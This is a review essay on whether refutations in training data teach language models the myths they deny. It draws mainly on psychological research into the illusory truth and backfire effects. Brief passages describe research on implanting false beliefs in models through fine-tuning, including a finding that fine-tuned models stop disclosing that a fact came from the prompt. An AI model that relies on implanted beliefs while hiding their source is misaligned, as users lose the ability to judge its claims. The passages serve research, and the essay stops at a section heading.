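# Does Training on Refutations Teach Language Models the Myth? Human Debunking Research as an Analogy

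## The question and the concepts it needs

Many people believe that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a myth, a false claim that many people believe or that circulates widely. Its origin is obscure. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* recounts that writers usually trace it to the psychologist William James's remark that people use only a small part of their mental and physical resources, or to a misquotation of Albert Einstein. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* describes a survey of the Brazilian public in which 59 percent of respondents with college degrees believed the myth.

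A refutation is text that states a myth and says that it is false, with or without the correct fact. A refutation of the brain myth might read, "It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains; scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part of it impairs some ability." This refutation supplies the correct fact, but it also contains the whole myth word for word.

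Psychologists have long asked whether refutations spread the claims they deny. A person who reads the refutation today may remember next month hearing something about 10 percent of the brain, but forget that it was false. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) explain the worry in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*. Memory of a correction fades with time while the claim stays about as familiar, and people tend to rate familiar statements as truer (the illusory truth effect).

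The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their training text is full of refutations. But a model doesn't retain a refutation the way a person does. Training on one slightly shifts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, and the weights hold no separate record of the occasion, such as a date or a page. It is not obvious in advance whether this shift makes the model more likely to repeat the myth, more likely to reject it, or either one depending on how a user asks.

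### How a language model takes in a sentence

Developers train language models to predict the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. In the sentence "It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains", the procedure raises the probability of "brains" given the words before it. It does the same for every other token in the sentence, including the rest of the myth.

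Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process, and it uses a broad collection of text. Much of that text comes from the web, which contains both the brain myth and refutations of it. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) start from the observation that a model's internet training text probably includes both pages that promote a popular myth and pages that debunk it.

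Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer chooses the text and which of its tokens count toward the training error. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned models on documents that treated a claim as true. They placed a statement of the claim above each document but computed the training error only on the document. Training therefore adjusted the weights to predict the document's words given the claim, not to predict the statement of the claim.

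A model can also read a sentence in context, that is, in its prompt, where the text influences the answer but changes no weights. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives an early example from DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow. When Sparrow was asked what percentage of the brain a human uses and was given a search result saying that studies had debunked the 10 percent myth, it answered that we use the whole brain. Models also tend to mention the source when they use information from the prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of an ordinary model, its responses almost always identified the source of a fact if they relied on it. On simple questions, only 9 percent of responses acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on documents about ten thousand other facts, the figure was 86 percent.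 What a model does with text in its prompt therefore depends on its earlier training.

### What to do with the refutation

People who prepare training data must decide how to handle sentences like the one about the brain. They can remove text that mentions the myth, keep refutations as they are, or keep them and label the claim as false.

Supporters of removal argue that a model cannot easily be made to reproduce what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes this case for dangerous biology, seeking a safeguard that survives tampering by people who download the model and train it further. The paper filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data. It also tested whether teaching the model deliberate errors about the subject would protect better than filtering alone, as expected, but found no compelling evidence that it did. The parallel with myths is loose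 because information about biological threats is unwanted for being true and useful to an attacker, whereas a refutation of the brain myth contains a fact that most developers would like the model to have. A filter that looks for "10 percent of their brains" removes that fact along with the myth.

That loss is the main argument for leaving refutations alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how text about AI systems affects models trained on it, added favourable documents to both filtered and unfiltered data and compared the results. Filtering brought marginal further gains in most settings, which the researchers judged too small to justify the complexity of filtering at scale and the risk of losing useful text. Discussion of AI is not a factual myth, but filtering at scale has much the same drawbacks in both cases. Ordinary refutations may also be effective already. Koopman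 and Zuccon suggest that models may endorse few popular myths because their training text refuted those myths more often than it supported them. They could not check this, since most developers do not disclose their training data.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) argue for labels in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, on the grounds that a model trained on filtered data has never seen certain falsehoods and so has not learned to reject them. They propose that 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning text consist of false claims, each explicitly labelled as false and paired with a correction. Without clear labelling, they write, "immunization becomes poison". It is still unclear how effective labels are, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that disclaimers on documents written as if a false claim were true weakened the implanted belief only when the claim was egregious. A refutation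 is an easier case, because the denial is part of the text itself.

### Knowing of a myth, endorsing it, and knowing the fact

Choosing among these policies requires knowing what would count as a bad result. "The model learned the myth" can mean that the model has information about the myth, endorses it, or lacks the correct fact. Tests often don't distinguish among these meanings.

Knowing that a myth exists is harmless and usually desirable. A neurologist who debunks the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains knows it better than most people who believe it. Koopman and Zuccon tested models on 50 popular psychology myths, including this one. They asked each model to explain why a statement was a myth and, separately, to write a short passage arguing that it was true. The models could do both, although for eight of the myths the researchers had to reword the request for a supporting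 passage after a refusal. Writing a persuasive paragraph for the 10 percent claim therefore shows only that a model knows the claim and the kind of arguments people make for it.

A model endorses a claim if it asserts or relies on the claim when asked, as measured by a stated test. The test must be stated because results vary with it. When asked neutrally whether each of 50 myths was true, the four models in Koopman and Zuccon's study endorsed between 8 and 24 percent, compared with 51 and 63 percent in the human results used for comparison. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite order for statements about autism, with error rates of 44.8 percent for models and 36.2 percent for people. The form of the request can matter even more than the topic. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 false premises, first alone and then inside a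 routine work request that discouraged unsolicited comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the premises when they stood alone and 10.0 percent inside the requests. The instruction against comments explains some of this difference, but a model that writes the requested text around a false premise is still relying on it, and a test that only asks whether the premise is true would miss this.

Most researchers in this area use "belief" in a similarly behavioural sense. Sutradhar and Roger explicitly define a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. The comparison with human readers requires only this behavioural sense, and "endorsement" has the advantage of not implying anything beyond behaviour.

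Rejecting a myth does not guarantee knowing the correct fact. Someone could accept that people do not use only 10 percent of their brains and still think the figure is 30 percent. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test made of questions that many people answer wrongly, includes a question about what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. The model GPT-J answered about 20 percent, which is neither the usual myth nor the truth. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) altered a model's internal activity while it was answering, to make its answers more truthful. Before the change, the model gave the 10 percent figure for the brain. Afterwards, it said that the brain uses about 10 percent of the body's energy. This answer no longer repeated the myth, but it did not address the question, and the true figure for energy is nearer 20 percent.

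People show the opposite gap. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* found that a course in educational psychology improved students' knowledge of neuroscience without reducing their belief in myths about the brain.

### What it takes to say that a correction backfired

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) defines a backfire effect as an increase in belief in misinformation after a correction, compared with belief before the correction or among people who received none. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* also counts increased reliance on the misinformation. The version that concerns refutations of myths is the familiarity backfire effect, in which a correction makes the myth familiar and so leaves people believing it more than if they had seen no correction.

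This is a much stronger claim than saying that a correction only partly worked. People often keep reasoning from misinformation after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A reader whose confidence in the brain myth drops from 8 out of 10 to 4 may still reason from it, but the correction has helped.

Suppose that 100 people read the refutation and that 20 of them call the myth true a week later. To judge whether the refutation worked, we need an untreated group of similar people who read nothing about the brain. This group shows how many of the readers would have called the myth true without the refutation. If 50 out of 100 untreated people call it true, the refutation worked well, but if only 10 do, it backfired.

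Measuring the same people before and after a correction does not fully solve the problem either, because people's answers to survey questions vary from one time to the next. Someone who gives an unusually low rating the first time will probably give a higher one the second time, even without a correction, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors illustrated this with simulated ratings from 30 people, lowering each person's second rating by 2.5 points as if a correction had worked. When the ratings were unreliable, some people who started low still ended higher, and so looked like cases of backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, later found this pattern in real data. They had people rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart, and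 included a control group that received no corrections. The less reliably people rated a claim, the more often it seemed to backfire (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in two experiments).

Measuring belief can also contaminate the control condition, because asking people whether they believe that humans use 10 percent of their brains exposes them to the myth. Ecker and colleagues therefore began with indirect questions, which don't state the claim but whose answers depend on whether people believe it, and asked for direct ratings afterwards. For the brain myth, an indirect question might be how likely an injury to a random part of the brain is to cause lasting harm.

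With models, a control that saw nothing is usually a copy trained on an equal amount of unrelated text, because further training changes a model whatever the text's content. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on false statements about capital cities, and its accuracy on a broad exam fell by 4.39 percentage points. A copy trained on the true capitals fell by only 0.31 points less, so most of the drop was not due to the statements being false.

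Tian and Rizoiu applied the same logic to Facebook posts claiming that police had made more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. Models trained on corrected versions did so in 3, and models trained on neutral text in 1. The gap of two answers between corrected and neutral training is far too small to establish a backfire, and on another measure in the same study the corrected models did better than the neutral ones. The researchers asked for the number of people charged and checked whether the reply fell on the right side of two fixed thresholds. The corrected models were wrong in 48 of 96 cases, while the neutral models, which had never seen the posts, were wrong in 68.

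## Repeated statements seem truer: the illusory truth effect

The worry about refutations depends on the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Most of their experiments test the effect of repetition alone, using statements that nobody is trying to refute. A smaller number test repeated statements that are marked as false.

### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible but obscure claims about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and had them rate their confidence that each one was true or false. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give the examples that lithium is the lightest of all metals (true) and that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (false, since it is a rodent).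 Participants gave ratings on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared on all three occasions and others on only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false. Ratings of the others did not change, so participants were not simply giving higher ratings to all statements over time.

Most later experiments use a slightly different procedure. In the exposure phase, participants see half of the statements and do a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, which follows immediately or up to several weeks later, they rate the truth of all the statements, old and new, in random order. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Careful experimenters also rotate the statements, so that each one is old for some participants and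 new for others. Otherwise, the difference could arise because some statements were more believable to begin with.

Participants in these experiments are mostly guessing. Few people have any idea whether a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days, one of Hassan and Barber's statements. A higher rating for such a statement is a slight lean towards "true" rather than a conviction.

### How large the effect is

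The largest summary of this research, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants in total. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings and adjusted slightly for small samples.

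The average effect was 0.57 before any correction for bias, according to their *Supplementary Information*. But small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as we would expect if small studies that found no effect often went unpublished. An earlier review had found that a suspiciously high 96 percent of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues therefore estimated how effect size varies with a study's imprecision and calculated what a perfectly precise study would find. This lowered the average to 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44. Given the spread of ratings in Hassan and Barber's experiments, an effect of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

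The corrected figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Many studies did not report the statistics needed to calculate g, so the researchers had to estimate 136 standard deviations and 282 correlations. Different choices for these estimates gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44. The correction method is also less accurate when studies differ greatly, as these do. None of this makes it likely that the true average is zero.

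The effect also varied a lot around the average. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. Paraphrasing a statement did not reliably weaken the effect. The estimate was higher for paraphrases than for exact repetition (0.63 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant and only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrases. Rewording a myth before refuting it therefore probably still counts as repeating it for the purposes of this effect.

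It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across studies with longer delays, but those studies also differed in many other ways. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The trajectory of truth*, provide better evidence because they varied the delay within a single study, testing people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The effect appeared at all four delays but shrank as the delay grew, which suggests that one exposure has a modest influence that fades.

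### What further repetitions add

People come across popular myths many times, but most experiments show a statement only once before the test. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed statements more than once. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments to test the effect of more repetitions. In the larger one, 57 people saw 32 trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times each, and rated how interesting a statement was every time they saw it. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and 32 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

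The average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for statements shown once, 4.78 for those shown 9 times, 4.72 for 18 and 4.87 for 27. The first showing produced about half of the total rise. The next eight added half a point, and the eighteen after that added less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant. In the other experiment, which had up to nine showings, the average similarly rose from 3.76 for new statements to 4.27 after one showing and 4.69 after nine.

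Hassan and Barber describe the relationship between the number of showings and the truth rating as logarithmic. They added one to the number of showings before taking the logarithm so that they could include new statements, which had zero showings. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of this total adds the same amount to the rating. This curve fitted the data better than a straight line, but the ratings seem to level off even faster than it predicts. The first showing doubled the total from 1 to 2 and added 0.62 points to the rating. Going from 9 showings to 27 raised the total from 10 to 28, almost one and a half doublings, but added only 0.09 points.

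All the statements were true, partly because the researchers did not want to leave participants with false beliefs. The curve probably applies to obscure falsehoods too, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects for true and false statements (0.46 and 0.33).

If so, the danger of repeating a myth depends on how well known it is. Hassan and Barber cite a survey in which 48 percent of teachers in Great Britain and 46 percent in the Netherlands believed that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Someone who has heard this claim for years is on the flat part of the curve, so one more mention in a refutation should make it seem barely any truer. The increase would be largest for a reader who had never heard the claim, which is why Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick asked specifically whether corrections spread misinformation to new audiences.

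### Statements that people know to be false

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted common knowledge. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people do not know the answer.

They also compared two models of how a person decides whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory for the relevant fact and go by how easily the statement comes to them only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, a statement that is easy enough to process gets the answer "true" straight away, and people search their memory only if this does not happen. Let K be the probability of retrieving the relevant fact, F the probability that ease of processing leads to the answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true"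 when a person has nothing else to go on. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

These models differ most when people know the fact well. Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the knowledge-first model, the share of people calling the falsehood true rises from 6 to 7 percent. Under the fluency-first model, it rises from 24 to 43 percent. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, which suggests that education may not protect people from repeated myths.

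Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute this conclusion. They note that the original knowledge-first model had no unique solution, because different combinations of F and G produced identical predictions. The model also assumed that people retrieve a fact as easily when reading a false statement as when reading a true one. But a false statement is arguably a poorer reminder of the truth, and the reader must also notice the contradiction. After they repaired the model, both accounts fitted seven existing datasets about equally well. The older experiments could not settle the question, partly because their "known" falsehoods were not always well known. By one criterion in the 2015 study, a falsehood counted as known if 60 percent of a separate group answered the corresponding question correctly.

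Shechter and Klauer then used falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. In an experiment with 198 people, repetition had its largest effect on true statements (a standardised difference of 0.37), followed by plausible falsehoods (0.25) and implausible falsehoods (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model did not, even when the researchers let fluency work differently for implausible statements.

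In their other experiment, 126 students read either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, though this time neither fitted well.

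Knowledge therefore seems to offer more protection than the 2015 paper's title suggests, at least when people are very sure of the fact. The protection is incomplete, since repetition made even the implausible falsehoods seem slightly truer. Popular myths are rarely that implausible. The claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains sounds reasonable to many educated people, so most readers of a refutation probably have less knowledge to protect them than Shechter and Klauer's participants did.

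### When something marks the statement as false

Ye and colleagues also included 40 effect sizes from conditions closer to a refutation, in which something during the exposure phase indicated that a statement was false. On average, the illusory truth effect reversed, and people rated these statements as less true than statements they had never seen (g = −0.18, confidence interval −0.33 to −0.03). The effect was 0.43 without any such cue and 0.70 with a cue that the statement was true.

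The new statements act as the untreated control here, so the average result for the marked falsehoods was the opposite of a backfire.

The *Supplementary Information* shows that the result varied greatly with the kind of cue. The number of effect sizes behind each estimate is in brackets.

| Kind of cue | Effect when the cue meant "false" | Effect when the cue meant "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying phrase, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 (10) | 0.16 (7) |
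| Reliability of the source, such as one voice that always states falsehoods | −0.21 (16) | 0.64 (16) |
| Label attached to the statement | 0.27 (5) | −0.60 (1) |
| Feedback right after each judgement | −0.58 (2) | 0.67 (2) |
| Feedback after the exposure phase or just before the test | −0.90 (7) | 0.75 (7) |

(The article's main text prints figures from −0.57 to −1.12 for several of the "false" cues. Those are differences from the condition without a cue.)

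Most of these estimates are based on only a few results and could easily change. Labels are the most worrying case, because people still tended to rate statements labelled as false as slightly truer than new ones. But that estimate is based on only five effect sizes, and its confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.57, so labels may or may not remove the whole effect. The label's wording probably matters. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which a notice that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, while an explicit "false" eliminated the effect.

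Feedback after the exposure phase looks the most effective, but its timing makes it look more effective than it is. Some participants received the correction at the start of the test, so they had little time to forget it. People who read a refutation usually encounter the claim again much later, when they may no longer remember the refutation. Some early experiments suggested that people may even misremember a warning about a claim as an endorsement.

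General warnings seem to reduce the illusory truth effect less than information about a particular statement does. When experimenters warned participants before the exposure phase that some statements might be false, the effect was 0.34, compared with 0.44 without a warning, and the difference was not significant. This comparison is weak because, for 162 of the 366 cases, Ye and colleagues could not tell whether participants had received a warning.

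Judging the truth of each statement at first exposure reduces the effect more. The effect was 0.10 when people did this, compared with 0.47 when they only read or listened. The benefit appears to wear off after about two days, which would explain why Hasher and colleagues still found the effect when their participants judged truth at every session, with sessions two weeks apart.

People who think about accuracy also need knowledge to check the statement against. In research that the British Psychological Society describes, rating the truth of statements protected people from the effect when they knew the relevant fact, for example that Mercury, not Venus, is the closest planet to the sun. It did not protect them from obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. A refutation that includes the correct fact gives readers some of the knowledge they lack,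 which a bare warning does not.

### Why people trust repetition

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people read and understand a statement. A repeated statement is easier to process. People have learned that true statements tend to be easier to process, so they take the ease as a sign of truth, without noticing that it came from repetition.

The best evidence for the fluency explanation comes from experiments without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speaker easy to understand, even though a clear font is no evidence that a statement is true. Fluency also explains why repetition makes both true and false statements seem truer. If each further repetition makes a statement only slightly easier to process, fluency explains why the gains shrink too.

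Another explanation is that trusting repetition is reasonable when most sources are reliable. Suppose that people are twice as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. Someone who starts out undecided and hears the claim once should give it a two-in-three chance of being true. If a second, independent person asserts it, that chance should rise to four in five. On this view, participants in the experiments are using a sensible rule in an unusual setting, where the experimenter has chosen the statements without regard to how often anyone asserts them.

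The two explanations are compatible, because fluency could be how people keep track of what they have heard. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the meta-analysis objected to an early draft that treated every inference from fluency to truth as a mistake. Ease of processing does go along with coherence, agreement with what a person already knows and social consensus. The inference is mistaken when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the font.

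Still, the explanations make different predictions in some cases. If people weighed evidence carefully, repetition by the same source should have almost no effect on their judgment. Yet Hassan and Barber's participants rated statements they had seen nine times in one experiment as truer than those they had seen once. Together with the font results, this suggests that people respond to how easily they process a statement and do not carefully count independent sources.

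Findings on unreliable sources, however, suggest that people don't rely on ease of processing alone. A statement is presumably about as easy to process on a second reading whether it first came from a reliable source or an unreliable one, so if only ease mattered, the source would make no difference. But the effect was 0.64 for statements from sources marked as reliable and −0.21 for those from sources marked as unreliable. Hassan and Barber also describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition tended to make the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered belief. People evidently consider why they are hearing something again, at least when the reason is obvious.

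If people adjusted their trust to the reliability of what they read, repetition should have less effect when more of the statements are false. Ye and colleagues found no sign of this, but their result is weaker evidence against the reasonable-inference account than it seems, because participants usually cannot tell which obscure statements are false and so have little chance to discover that a list is unreliable. When experimenters give people a chance to learn that easily processed statements tend to be false, the illusory truth effect can reverse. This reversal fits a learned rule better than a fixed tendency to believe whatever is easy to process.

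The most plausible reading is that people use ease of processing as a rough substitute for evidence when they remember nothing more specific about a claim. If they remember that the source was unreliable or that someone refuted the claim, they can use that instead. A refutation's effect on belief would then depend largely on whether the reader still remembers the denial when the myth comes up again. That is harder to ensure than it sounds, and Ye and colleagues note that even the benefit of labelling sources as reliable or unreliable may depend on whether people recall the label when they judge a claim.

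## Early experiments in which debunking seemed to spread the myth

If readers forget a denial sooner than the claim it denies, a refutation could reduce belief in a myth at first but increase it a week later. Several experiments between 2005 and 2017 seemed to show this effect. By 2011, the early results had persuaded some psychologists to advise communicators not to mention a myth, even to deny it.

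### Warnings that turned into recommendations

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues showed 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86 health claims, such as that aspirin destroys tooth enamel and that corn chips contain twice as much fat as potato chips. Each claim stayed on the screen for five seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared for a second and a half. Half of the claims appeared once and half three times, always with the same label. Either half an hour or three days later, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and judged each "true", "false" or "new".

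The researchers expected older adults to have more trouble. Ageing weakens people's memory of where and how they learned something, but it has little effect on whether it feels familiar.

After half an hour, older adults called 28 percent of the "false" claims true if they had seen them once and 17 percent if they had seen them three times, so repeating the warning had helped. After three days the figures were 28 and 40 percent, so repetition now made them more likely to call a "false" claim true. They were not simply answering at random, since they called only 16 to 19 percent of the "true" claims false. Repetition still helped younger adults after three days, when they called 24 percent of the "false" claims true after one warning and 14 percent after three.

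The rise from 28 to 40 percent amounts to only about one more claim per person, among roughly 16 older adults, because each person saw nine "false" claims once and nine three times. Part of the rise could also have come from the third answer option, "new", which people could choose if they had forgotten a claim entirely. They chose it more often for claims they had seen only once. But when Skurnik and colleagues left out the claims that people failed to recognise, the pattern was the same.

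A more serious limitation is that no comparison group judged the claims without seeing any labels. The researchers had other people rate the claims in a pretest, and used the ratings to choose claims that were not obviously true or false. The experiment therefore shows that three warnings can work less well than one, but it does not show that warnings are worse than giving no warning. All the claims were in fact true, because the researchers did not want to teach people medical falsehoods. Anything participants already knew would have pushed them towards answering "true", although this does not explain why repetition helped at first and hurt later.

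Real myths often circulate for years before a reader sees a correction, and a second experiment came closer to this. It tested 51 younger and 31 older adults after 20 minutes. Some participants saw a claim twice with question marks in place of the label, then a third time with the label. Older adults in this group called 35 percent of the claims labeled "false" true, compared with 24 percent of those they had seen once, with the label. A warning thus worked less well on a claim that was already familiar. Skurnik and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether one warning about a familiar claim is better than none, because every claim eventually received a label.

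### The flu vaccine flyer

The best-known example of a familiarity backfire effect comes from an unpublished experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. They gave some participants a flu vaccination flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that contrasted facts with myths, such as the claim that the vaccine's side effects are worse than the flu. Others read a version containing only the facts, and a control group read no flyer. Everyone answered questions either immediately or 30 minutes later.

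The results are known mainly from a book chapter by Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, which cites a manuscript under review. According to a copy of the study's registry entry on the website Syfrah, the researchers aimed for 175 participants aged 18 to 26. With three flyer conditions and two delays, that would be about 29 people per group.

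Immediately after reading the flyer with myths, people called 4 percent of the myths true and 3 percent of the facts false. Half an hour later, they called 15 percent of the myths true and 2 percent of the facts false. This suggests that they were leaning towards "true" for anything familiar, since both kinds of error should have increased if they had forgotten what they read and guessed.

Even so, the readers rejected 85 percent of the myths. The chapter does not report how many myths people accepted without reading a flyer, so the flyer may have greatly reduced belief in them. Some later accounts made the result sound more dramatic. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* (2016), a review of research on vaccine communication, reports that most people had difficulty telling the myths from the facts after 30 minutes.

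The results for attitudes and intentions are potentially more damaging because they include the control group. According to Schwarz and colleagues, both flyers at first made people more willing to get vaccinated. After 30 minutes the facts-only flyer still had this effect, but people who had read the flyer with the myths were less willing than people who had read nothing. That would be a true backfire, though in intentions rather than in belief in the myths.

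The chapter gives no figures for this comparison, and the registry summary reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Memory for Flu Facts and Myths and Effects on Vaccine Intentions* makes a weaker claim. It reports that 30 minutes after reading the flyer with myths, people had lower intentions to get vaccinated than both those who had just read it and those who had read only the facts. It does not report whether their intentions fell below the control group's. Without a full report, readers cannot tell whether the flyer backfired or only lost its effect.

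Familiarity may not have caused the apparent backfire. *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post about later research, points out that vaccination is a contentious subject. People may resist a correction because it challenges their worldview, whether or not it repeats a myth.

### A week after reading about vaccine myths

Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, provided a full report, a longer delay, and a control group that answered the same questions about belief, all of which the flyer experiment lacked. They randomly assigned 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples to four groups. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths against ten facts; the last pair addressed the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Another saw tables comparing the risks of the diseases with those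 of the vaccine. A third saw pictures of sick, unvaccinated children, and the control group read unrelated advice about medical care.

The reported figures imply that immediately after reading the booklet, people believed the autism claim about a third of a point less than the control group did, on a five-point scale. A week later, they believed it 0.8 points more than the control group did. They were also 0.97 points more hesitant than the control group about vaccinating a future child, on a six-point scale. The forgetting explanation predicts this pattern, and the comparison with a control group makes this the most direct early evidence of a backfire in belief.

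But the effect seems too large for familiarity alone to explain. A difference of 0.8 points is about 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of repetition that Ye and colleagues estimated. The autism myth was already well known, and everyone, including the control group, had read it in a questionnaire at the start, so one more encounter should have added little.

The effect of the pictures of sick children is also hard to explain by familiarity. The pictures contained no list of myths, yet after a week, people who had seen them scored 2.17 points higher than the control group on a six-point scale of belief in serious vaccine side effects. The booklet group's belief in side effects also rose by 0.7 points during the week, but Pluviano and colleagues do not report that it ended significantly above the control group's. Something other than familiarity, perhaps anxiety about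 illness, evidently influenced at least some of the answers.

Each group had only 30 people, so chance differences between groups could also have affected the results. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) notes that the researchers measured attitudes before the experiment but did not use those measurements in their analyses. It also reports a failed attempt to replicate the findings.

### Losing the label

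To explain these results, researchers proposed that people store a claim separately from the information that it is false, and that they lose access to that information first.

Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who studies misinformation, describes the process in a post on Shaping Tomorrow's World. A person who learns that the mouthwash Listerine does not relieve colds attaches a "negation tag" to the claim that it does. The claim later comes to mind automatically and feels familiar, but recalling the tag takes deliberate effort, as does recalling where one heard the claim. Someone who doesn't make that effort, or whose memory of the tag has faded, finds the claim familiar and has no reason to doubt it.

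This would explain why repeated warnings could help older adults after half an hour but mislead them after three days. Each warning would have strengthened both their memory of the label and the claim's familiarity, but the memory of the label would have faded faster. It also fits the finding that younger adults made about the same errors after three days as older adults made after half an hour, as if the younger adults were forgetting the labels more slowly.

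Schwarz and colleagues add that people may remember who issued a warning but forget that it was a warning. In 2000 a rumour about flesh-eating bananas spread on the internet. People came to attribute it to the CDC and the *Los Angeles Times*, both of which had tried to debunk it. A denial from a trusted source could therefore make a myth more believable.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

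The psychologist Daniel Gilbert offers one reason to think that people store the label separately. He argued that people initially accept every statement they understand, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes additional effort. Gilbert took this idea from the philosopher Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, someone who reads "It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains" briefly believes the myth before rejecting it, and continues to believe it if anything prevents the rejection.

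In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) presented statements, including definitions from an invented vocabulary, and told participants which were true and which were false. On some trials, they interrupted participants as they processed this information. Interruption made participants more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. This is what we would expect if people accept statements automatically and need time to reject them.

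Steinberg, a philosopher who writes on Spinoza, notes that psychologists and others have disputed this theory for decades. One objection is that the mistaken belief may arise during the test, not during reading. An interrupted participant may never have taken in the word "false". When the statement appears again, the participant finds it familiar and, having no other information about it, answers "true". This would explain the errors without assuming that anyone believed the statement at first.

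Skurnik and colleagues argue that their results favour this alternative. On Gilbert's account, repeated warnings should make people more likely to attach a "false" tag, and the better performance after half an hour suggests that they did. The repeated claims should then still have had an advantage after three days, but older adults did worse on them. A defender of Gilbert could reply that people lose tags over time, but forgetting alone would at most erase the advantage of repetition. To explain why the repeated claims ended up seeming truer than the others, the defender would also have to assume that familiarity influences the later judgement, and initial acceptance would then explain little of the result.

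Skurnik and colleagues mention that the illusory truth effect can reverse when people think familiar claims are likely to be false. It is hard to see why this expectation would reverse the effect if people had simply stored every claim as true and failed to correct some of them.

Because the interruption experiments used invented words, they also do not establish that people briefly accept everything they understand, including claims they know to be false. Nobody can recognise a false definition of a made-up word without being told, whereas someone who reads that Paris is in Spain already knows this is false and may reject it while reading.

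These objections don't refute the forgetting explanation, which requires only that people store the label separately from the claim and forget the label sooner. They need not have believed the claim to begin with.

### Negations that stay attached

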